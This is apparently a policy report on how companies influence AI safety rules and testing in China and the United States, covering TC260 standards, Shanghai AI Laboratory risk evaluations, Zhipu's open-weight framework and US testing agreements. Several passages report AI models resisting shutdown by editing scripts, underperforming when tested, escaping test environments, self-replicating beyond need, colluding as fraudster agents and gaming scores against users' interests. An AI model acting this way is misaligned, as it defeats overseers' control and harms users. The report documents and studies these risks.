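On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. A special group on emerging technologies had previously handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, none of WG9's four vice-chairs comes from a company; they come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (a government cybersecurity body).

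WG9's ordinary membership is broader than its leadership. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the group admitted Concordia AI, which is neither a government body nor a large developer. Members can contribute to drafts, but the leaders are better placed to decide which drafts the group starts.

TC260 published six priorities for the year on 4 April:

- grading the security of AI applications;
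- assessing the maturity of organisations' security capabilities;
- services that imitate human interaction;
- AI agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Most of these concern products that companies already sell. The work on guardrails has the clearest link to frontier risk. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards, including a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, according to Concordia AI. SESEC reported three rounds of public comment on the plan while it was still preliminary, so companies had several chances to influence which standards came first.

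The work on agents is further along. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report deals mainly with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also recommends limits on what agents may do by themselves and ways for people to intervene. These last measures may burden developers most, because an agent that often stops to ask permission is less useful to customers.

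Zhou has pushed for attention to more distant risks, calling at WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Mutual recognition could spare companies that sell abroad from repeating tests, but Zhou's laboratory also has its own reasons to want it.

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

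Loss of control has become more prominent in each yearly version of TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

| Version | Known authors | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | TC260 | Provisions on preventing loss of human control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT under CAC guidance, with laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei | A governance principle of its own; emergency controls for extreme situations |
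| 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 under CAC guidance, with two state institutes, other research bodies and unnamed companies | Examples of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers; a warning about self-improving AI; an appendix on agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. In version 2.0 (2025), TC260 made preventing loss of control a governance principle. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change in approach a "major leap", according to China Daily. An appendix put human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI, and the countermeasures included "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Version 2.0 also covered the danger that extremists could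 use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. As a countermeasure, TC260 proposed excluding sensitive material from training data.

In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Some reportedly broke out of their test environments and entered real external systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction may exceed human control.

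Companies helped with at least the last two versions. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) mentions "leading enterprises" among the drafters of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements. For version 3.0, Xinhua names two state institutes, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC centre for data and technology, and mentions companies without naming them. None of these accounts attributes a specific passage to a company.

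The passages on open-source models matter most to developers such as Alibaba. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of models that anyone can download. TC260 warned that criminals could easily turn them into "malicious models". However, the only technical remedy it offered for these risks was better assessment of how the models' flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. This remedy required little of Alibaba, as did the open-source clause in the AI Safety Commitments.

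Version 3.0 goes further and includes prohibitions on some conduct when people download and use open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on a Chinese-language news site. In the interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick even though it is not mandatory. Companies also gained from version 3.0, in which TC260 recommends regulatory "sandboxes" where they can try new products under supervision and correct mistakes.

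The framework matters to companies because parts of it can become standards quickly. TC260 drafted its plan for standards within four months of the framework's version 1.0, and some of the planned standards on labelling had taken effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States will.

Risk grading is likely to be the next test of companies' influence on the rules. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced a scheme that grades a system by how it is used, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. If regulators required extra testing for the top two grades, a company with hundreds of millions of users would want less weight put on scale, while a small developer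 of medical AI would want less put on the type of use. Drafts of the grading standard could show which of them got more of what it wanted.

TC260 has also named companies as drafters of softer guidance. In May 2026 it issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to write, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The guidelines encourage an open-source ecosystem, which these companies favour. They also call for human control at key stages and advise users to avoid emotional dependence on AI.

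### Two other committees

In December 2024, MIIT set up its own committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee writes industry standards, which rank below national ones. A March 2025 draft plan covered topics such as data security, model interpretability and agent safety, with completion expected in two to three years. Companies can reach the committee through AIIA, which works with it on standards. Wei Kai of CAICT helps lead both this committee and WG9, so a company that persuades him of a technical point may be able to affect both sets of standards.

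Companies had a larger part in founding an AI security committee at the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry association. *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* (Gao) lists Alibaba Cloud and Huawei among the initiators. The committee launched in October 2023 with 58 member organisations, including universities, research institutes and other AI companies. Its remit covers the security of language models, content, privacy and intellectual property.

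Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped start the committee, but state-backed institutions took the leading posts. The first chair, Lu Wei, was a deputy director of CNCERT. The vice-chairs came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the secretary-general came from the association.

The association also issues its own standards. Its 2025 guidelines on generative AI for minors list many companies as drafters, including NetEase's education business and a maker of children's devices. At least nine of the individual drafters also worked on the national standard for generative AI, and Lenovo and Beike are among the drafting organisations for both. A company whose staff sit on several drafting groups can raise the same concern in each. So can state specialists. One of the nine has the same name as Zhang Zhen, the CNCERT official who is now a vice-chair of WG9.

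### Two rules softened before adoption

Government agencies write and issue regulations. Companies can comment on a draft, but they are not named as drafters in a foreword, as they are for standards. In two important cases, the final regulation was less strict on companies than the draft.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's April 2023 draft regulation on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. No company could guarantee this for text collected from much of the internet. The final measures, issued in July, instead required developers to take effective steps to improve the data. Companies had reason to object to the original wording, but any university researcher who had trained a language model could have raised the same problem.

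The CAC published the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final measures, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry. The involvement of these three fits Singer and colleagues' explanation that the state wanted to revive growth, though the ministries may also have passed on complaints from companies they work with.

The relief for developers was also incomplete. The final measures did not require them to give an impossible guarantee about their training data, but three months later TC260 released the preliminary draft of its detailed safety requirements, which included numerical tests of what that data contained.

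The second case is the regulation on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026. The December 2025 draft covered all "human-like" AI. The final version covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tools such as educational tutors and office assistants. The draft also required a person to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

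Concordia AI had expected the agencies to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale. A provider with millions of users would need trained staff available day and night to take over conversations. Companies know these costs best and probably mentioned them in their comments. But outside analysts predicted the change, so officials may also have recognised the problem without being told.

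Other edits look more like industrial policy. The agencies added "promotion" to the title of a chapter on "service regulation", and added childcare and support for special populations to the uses they encourage. Companies would welcome both changes, but the government has its own reasons to make them, because China's population is ageing and officials want AI to help with care.

The same regulation became stricter on children. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and replaces a single "minor mode" with several for different age groups. The ban closes off a possible market, so companies that make AI companions are unlikely to have asked for it. The agencies seem to have been willing to compromise on operating costs but not on child protection.

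Drafts can also become stricter. The AI ethics measures of April 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees. The final version dropped a qualification in the draft, "where conditions permit", that would have benefited smaller companies.

### Content rules that companies cannot avoid

Political content is the strongest evidence against the idea that companies write their own rules. Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI regulations, and do not expect this to change. The standard with 23 company drafters contains some of the most demanding requirements:

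- At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 listed risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of test questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of test questions that it should answer.
- Developers must not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

The limit on refusals is particularly inconvenient for companies because it rules out the easiest way to avoid political trouble, which is to have a model decline every question about Chinese politics. The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so developers have to train their models to give acceptable answers. The standard's assessment guide also calls for a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly.

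Large companies may still prefer these rules to vaguer ones, because with fixed thresholds they know when they have done enough. Baidu and Alibaba also had staff and software for filtering content before language models became popular, while a start-up has to build the same systems from scratch. The companies in the drafting group could therefore have gained an advantage over smaller rivals, even if none of them wanted political controls.

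Weak enforcement could also reduce the burden on companies. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. If CSET is right, companies may benefit more from weak enforcement than from their changes to the drafts.

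## State-backed laboratories and their links with companies

Some of China's most detailed public research on frontier risk comes from institutes that central or local government founded or funds. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese and foreign models and, unlike CAICT, usually names the models when it publishes the results. Companies helped create some of these institutes and supplied some of their leaders, but the main risk studies list no developers' staff as authors. The clearest exception came in November 2026, when Zhipu helped write a framework for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

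### Founders, leaders and partners

The Shanghai government launched Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded SenseTime, a facial recognition company, and still held a large stake in it. SenseTime worked with the laboratory on the first version of InternLM, the laboratory's language model. Zhou Bowen, who became director after Tang's death in December 2023, had run AI research at the online retailer JD.com.

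Tang's dual role tied one company unusually closely to a public laboratory, although he left before the laboratory published its main work on frontier risk. Zhou's background is weaker evidence of company influence, since a former executive may have no reason to favour an old employer.

Asia Society points out that the laboratory trains frontier models, does research with government support and runs a business, and might also have to judge its competitors' models. Training large models has given its staff the engineering knowledge they need to test them. But the laboratory has its own models to promote, so Alibaba or Zhipu might hesitate to give it confidential access to theirs.

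The founding partners of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) included Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Meituan and Megvii as well as universities. The science ministry and the Beijing government backed its creation in 2018. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, led BAAI's early large-model project, Wu Dao. Zhipu began as a transfer of technology from Tsinghua, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). In Beijing, the same people have moved between universities, state-backed laboratories and start-ups, which makes it hard to determine who influenced whom.

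The other two institutes are smaller. Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), according to Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's research partners. The university lists six companies as the institute's strategic partners: Zhongke Wenge, RealAI, Trusfort, Ascend Innovation, Smartcloud Testing and Jingxi Zhigu. None is a leading developer of general-purpose models. The university does not explain what the companies give or receive, so the partnerships may involve joint research or little more than a signed letter.

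Andrew Yao set up the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in 2020 with the city government's support. Its best-known connection to companies is through Yao's former students.

### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen presented the "AI-45° Law", the idea behind Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety work, at the World AI Conference in 2024. The idea is that a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Zhou argues that most developers are well below the line because they spend far more on capability than on safety.

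The "law" is a goal, not a prediction. It is hard to apply literally because capability and safety have no common unit, and a developer could move its model closer to the line by choosing an easier safety test. In July 2025 Zhou made the idea somewhat more concrete with a five-level scale for advanced AI and matching safety standards. According to Concordia AI, a system at level four, which outperforms 99% of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on its own development to stay safe.

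The idea has support in government. At CnAISDA's plenary that month, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC cited it as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

At the same conference, the laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the principle into procedures. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise and does not develop frontier models. The framework is guidance for developers and has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

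The thresholds are of two kinds. A red line marks an outcome that the authors consider unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Together they create three zones:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control deployment.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

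Evaluators place a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, what could cause the harm, and what capabilities the harm would require. For example, an agent that can write working attack code poses a greater risk if it can access a power grid's controls than if it runs on an isolated computer. A criminal group using the agent also poses a different threat from an agent that misunderstands its task.

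The red zone supplies the stopping point that the AI Safety Commitments lack, but developers are free to ignore the framework.

### The first tests, in July 2025

The laboratory tested existing models against these lines straight away. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) evaluated 18 models in seven areas of risk. Six of the models were from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral.

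| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
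| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

No model reached a red zone, but newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Capability was therefore rising faster than safety in those areas, contrary to what Zhou's law requires.

In the self-replication test, each model ran as an online service on a cluster of computers. When requests piled up, the model had to restore normal service, which it could do by launching copies of itself. The testers ran ten trials per model and counted how often it made copies and how often it made more than the task required. Three Alibaba models made more copies than required in every trial. Anthropic's Claude models also copied themselves in every trial, but never more than required.

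Adding copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy traffic, so a high replication rate partly measures competence. The excess copies and the results under changed instructions are more worrying. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 90% of trials under the standard instructions. When the testers forbade it to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources, the rate fell to 20%. When they added that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, the rate rose to 30%, a difference of only one trial in ten.

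The collusion test simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all of them AI agents. When DeepSeek's R1 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 41% of the users, far more than with any other model. The figure fell to 17% when the testers stopped the fraudsters from cooperating. The laboratory warned that open models with advanced reasoning often lack the safeguards of proprietary ones.

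The laboratory acknowledged that determined attackers might get more out of the models than its testers had. In some areas it also relied on benchmark scores without studying how much a model helps real people do harm. The zones are therefore best read as provisional, particularly for biological and chemical risks.

### The February 2026 edition

Seven months later, the laboratory updated the study in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It selected 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. It added models from five companies missing from the 2025 study (Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent) but included none from DeepSeek. It updated five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks.

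Several of the new results concern how models change after developers train them. When 1% to 5% of the examples in additional training data were misaligned, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. Agents that stored memories of past tasks learned shortcuts that raised their scores but harmed users' interests. Agents also reused unsafe tools they had made. Reminding them in the prompt to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

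In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers let agents built with OpenClaw read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instructions based on what they found. Attacks on these agents unexpectedly became less successful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents had picked up good habits from the forum, where 38% of the top posts dealt with safety or attacks. The researchers tested only a few open-source models this way.

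The team also made the self-replication test harder. An automated process kept shutting down parts of the agent's service, so the agent had to set up a separate copy elsewhere in the cluster to keep the service running. The published results for this test cover the 2025 models, not the 13 new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning succeeded in 70% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Many other models kept adding copies in the place where the process was removing them.

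This edition goes further than the first in proposing remedies. One training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62% without reducing their general capabilities. A developer could adopt a method like this without waiting for a regulator, but Liu and colleagues do not report that any has.

They concluded that current risks were manageable but needed closer monitoring. That judgement soon looked out of date. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Asia Society's account of that summer's conference in Shanghai. In August Concordia AI, which runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risk, reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

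### What companies contributed to the tests

The author lists of the main frontier-risk texts give little sign of company influence until late 2026.

| Work | Where the listed authors work | Staff of model companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk study, July 2025 | The laboratory and Concordia AI | None identified |
| Updated risk study, February 2026 | The laboratory | None identified |
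| ForesightSafety Bench, February 2026 | Beijing-AISI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related research bodies | None identified |
| Open-weight framework, November 2026 | Concordia AI and Zhipu | Three of eight contributors |

Three members of Concordia AI's technical staff co-wrote the 2025 study. Concordia AI also ran the tests for biological and chemical risks, which may explain why the laboratory did not update those tests in 2026, when it listed only its own staff as authors. The outside organisation with the clearest influence on the 2025 study was therefore a safety group.

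Beijing-AISI's main benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has no visible company authors either. It lists five affiliations, none of which is a major developer. Asia Society credits Zeng Yi's group with pushing Chinese research towards agent autonomy and catastrophic risk, subjects Zeng was promoting before the institute existed.

Company staff do take part in broader projects with these researchers. The World Internet Conference report on AI safety governance lists people from Tencent and Lenovo alongside Zeng's team and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory. What the Tencent and Lenovo staff contributed is unknown, as it is for Alibaba Cloud's staff.

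Neither edition of the risk study provides evidence that the laboratory had access to unreleased models. The laboratory chose from models available before its cut-off dates. In the first edition, it could download 13 of the 18 models, and it used the other five, all American, through their developers' online services. The second edition included two proprietary Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and a version of ByteDance's Doubao. Both were already on the market, so the laboratory did not need special permission to test them.

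Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. He also notes that thorough testing requires intermediate versions of a model and data on its internal workings. The laboratory has these for InternLM, but neither edition includes that model. Leaving it out meant that the laboratory did not have to evaluate its own work, but also that outsiders did not learn how a state-backed developer's model compared with the others.

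Companies could plausibly gain influence by donating computing power, which is scarce in China. Several people told Asia Society's contributors that American chip restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing. The studies contain only indirect evidence of company computing. The laboratory ran the self-replication tests on a commercial cloud platform, and Liu and colleagues quote commands that fetch software from a server belonging to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The laboratory was probably an ordinary customer. In the 2025 study, it thanked Concordia AI and several individuals for their help, but no company.

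Another sign of the laboratory's independence is that it published results by name, including results for self-replication and fraud that Alibaba and DeepSeek had good reason to dislike. DeepSeek's absence from the list of newer models in 2026 does not show that the laboratory made a concession, because DeepSeek could not have prevented it from testing models that anyone can download. The laboratory may have wanted to cover developers it had missed the first time.

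The study's method drew more clearly on foreign institutions than on Chinese companies. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's free software for evaluating models, alongside its own platform, OpenCompass. Inspect is particularly useful for tests that require a model to use tools and complete several steps. The laboratory also cited the risk policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the study as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with British and American ones in both the risks they cover and their methods.

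### Zhipu and the open-weight framework

By November 2026, the laboratory and Concordia AI had produced a second version of their risk framework. Concordia AI and Zhipu then wrote a companion to it for open-weight models. The companion uses the same six stages and the same yellow and red lines, but adapts the procedures that depend on a developer still controlling its model after release.

A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards and share the altered version, and the developer may never find out. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests. They also add a fourth consideration to the three in the original framework: how well society could withstand the harm.

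This framework is the strongest evidence that a Chinese developer has helped shape guidance on frontier risk. Three of the eight contributors work for Zhipu, which publishes its leading models openly, and the text reflects some of the company's interests. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length before turning to the risks. They apply the framework only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open-source community.

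Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, since they themselves emphasise that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or make users install a fix. These limits would matter as much if a model behaved dangerously on its own as they do for misuse. Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of control if evidence emerges, but by then it might be impossible to withdraw some of the models concerned.

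More cautious triggers could delay Zhipu's own releases, and Concordia AI supplied most of the contributors, so it would be wrong to conclude that Zhipu wrote the framework to suit itself. No earlier draft is public, so outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu or Concordia AI wanted to omit loss of control. Both had a plausible reason to, since TC260 and many foreign researchers also discuss open models mainly in terms of misuse.

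The framework does not commit Zhipu to anything, either. It invites developers to build on it but contains no promise that Zhipu will apply the thresholds to its next model. Some developers show signs of becoming more careful. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October it covered restrictions on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their measures of success. Zhipu's staged release is closer to what the laboratory's framework recommends than anything companies are known to have done under the AI Safety Commitments. But it came before the open-weight framework, and companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

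### Concordia AI as participant and record-keeper

Concordia AI also publishes the most widely used figures on Chinese safety research. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Its monthly count rose to about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

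Output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years. The first figure is an average and the others are for single months, but that difference cannot explain so much growth. The totals do not show how many papers had company authors. EconoTimes notes that the research groups are concentrated at universities, which fits the author lists of the main risk studies. It also found no figures on how much money reaches independent safety researchers, so company funding could be important without appearing in the record.

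Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026. Five days later, at the World AI Conference, it held a forum on frontier AI and agents whose speakers included Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. More than 20 experts and policymakers attended, and the organisers released several safety reports there, according to Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026).

Concordia AI is part of the field it measures. It writes frameworks with a state-backed laboratory and a developer, tests models, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, and decides which papers count as frontier safety research. It therefore knows things that outsiders don't, but it also has an interest in showing that the field is growing and that its partners' work matters. Its reports on public events are easy to check against other accounts, but its paper counts depend more on its own judgement, so it would be useful to compare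 them with a count by an organisation that has no partners in the field.

### State money in DeepSeek

The state also influences companies, through investment as well as regulation. In May 2026 China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a funding round for DeepSeek, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news from Georgetown University. This would have been the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. By late June, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had arranged a round of 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), with 30 billion yuan from large institutional investors, including the Chinese government. The digest's earlier item mentions a "$45 billion financing round", but that figure is probably DeepSeek's valuation.

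Liang kept full voting control, so the state cannot use its shares to outvote him on which risks DeepSeek studies or when it releases a model. The state may still influence the company. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on investors' belief in long-term state support. That gives DeepSeek a reason to anticipate what officials want, even if they make no requests.

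The investors' aims may have little to do with safety. A fund set up to develop China's chip industry is likely to have an interest in which chips DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek already runs its V4 model on Chinese chips. Neither ETO nor Asia Society mentions safety conditions on the investment, such as a requirement to give a state-backed laboratory early access to models.

Other developers are warier of state money. Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, according to Asia Society, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers and governments may distrust a partly state-owned supplier. A company that refuses the money must still follow the CAC's filing rules and China's 2026 export controls on AI. For most developers, these requirements matter more than a minority state shareholding.

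### BAAI and the US Entity List

In March 2025 the US government added BAAI to its Entity List of organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Organisations under US jurisdiction generally need a licence to sell or transfer controlled technology to those on the list. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject such as AI, and expects the listing to discourage such contact.

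The listing came a month after CnAISDA presented BAAI in Paris as one of its founding members. American researchers can still read BAAI's papers and speak at its conferences, but the listing complicates the cooperation that safety institutes find most useful, such as sharing unpublished test software or examining a model together. An American company or university would probably want legal advice before doing either, and might choose an unlisted partner instead.

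Some exchange with listed organisations has continued. The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025. In July 2026, the American research group FAR.AI and Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai whose participants contributed ideas to the framework that Zhipu helped to write. Concordia AI could bring the two sides together without a direct agreement between them.

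## The United States: a consortium with company members and agreements with developers

American developers have two formal ways to take part in their government's AI safety research. They can join a consortium of several hundred organisations, or sign an agreement that lets government staff test their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, runs both. The Trump administration has changed their aims since 2025. In June 2026 it also moved a central decision about testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks.

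### Joining the consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. To join, a company first sent a letter of interest (NIST, 2023). If NIST accepted it, the company signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. NIST expected members to contribute expertise in subjects such as AI measurement, system design, and how people and AI systems work in teams.

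The first members, which NIST (2024) listed that February, included Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, the chipmaker AMD, Bank of America, American University, the safety research group Apollo Research and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and state and local governments are also members. The consortium grew to more than 280 organisations. Frontier developers are a small minority of its members, as they are in China's AIIA, and a government body organises each group.

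Members first met in person in December 2024 to review the year's progress and discuss research priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. President Trump took office a few weeks later and rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day.

### The relaunch of 2026

The consortium still exists but seems to have done little for some time before its relaunch. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". When it announced the relaunch, NIST credited the consortium with laying a foundation for AI measurement but named no document that members had produced since 2025.

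The consortium will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote the use of American AI. FedScoop, another government technology site, described the change as part of a trend away from safety. NIST has planned six task groups:

- Testing and evaluation: writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will pass to private standards bodies.
- Annotation: building tools to assess the risks and effects of AI.
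- Measurement methods: finding gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- Limits of generative AI: studying misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- Documentation: writing templates that describe datasets, models and tests.
- Chemical and biological security: sharing methods for measuring these risks.

Companies can influence a text most directly through the zero drafts. Suppose Company X, the invented developer from earlier, wants a standard to let developers test their own models. Its engineers can argue for this in the task group, and again in the private standards body that receives the draft. Both times, they would face other members, including some of their competitors and customers.

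Government needs are more prominent in some of the other groups. The group on the limits of generative AI will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. The group on chemical and biological security has the closest connection to frontier risk and is the only one NIST describes as a restart of a group from the old consortium. None of the six focuses on loss of control, although the groups on evaluation could address it.

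The administration, rather than the members, set the new direction. In its notice, NIST (2026) based the change on a 2020 law, an executive order of January 2025 and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Some companies may have wanted a consortium with less emphasis on safety, and may have said so when the administration was preparing the Action Plan. There is no sign that NIST consulted the members about the new scope before announcing it.

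The amended contract also makes disagreement within the consortium harder to see. Members may describe their role only in a short statement that NIST has written, though they may also repost NIST's announcements. NIST asks them to clear opinion articles with its staff before publication. It would therefore be difficult for a company to say publicly that it had lost an argument in a task group, or for a university or union to say that a company had won one.

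### Testing agreements with five developers

The second arrangement began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, announced individual agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the consortium. The institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after release. This gave it a chance to find dangerous capabilities before the public could use them, a chance that consortium membership does not provide.

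In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He instructed it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI kept testing models, but national security became the main stated reason for the tests. The old institute had set up an interagency taskforce on national security risks, which continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

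On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

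Developers often provide versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. A model that refuses to discuss viruses might still be able to give detailed information about them, and testers can measure that ability only if the model answers. Supplying these versions also gives developers some influence, because testers who depend on them have a reason to stay on good terms.

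CAISI runs the evaluations and the administration sets their general purpose, but it is less clear how CAISI and the developers settle the details. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company can refuse a particular test or ask CAISI to remove a result before publication. Microsoft has agreed to work with government scientists on ways to test AI systems, so at least one developer is likely to influence methods as well as provide models.

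CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test models that anyone can download, and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested open models without asking the developers. CAISI published research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. American companies had no reason to object, since the research discouraged customers from using a foreign competitor.

### How the review period fell from 90 days to 30

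The administration added another layer of testing on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. It calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also help choose those partners.

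| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
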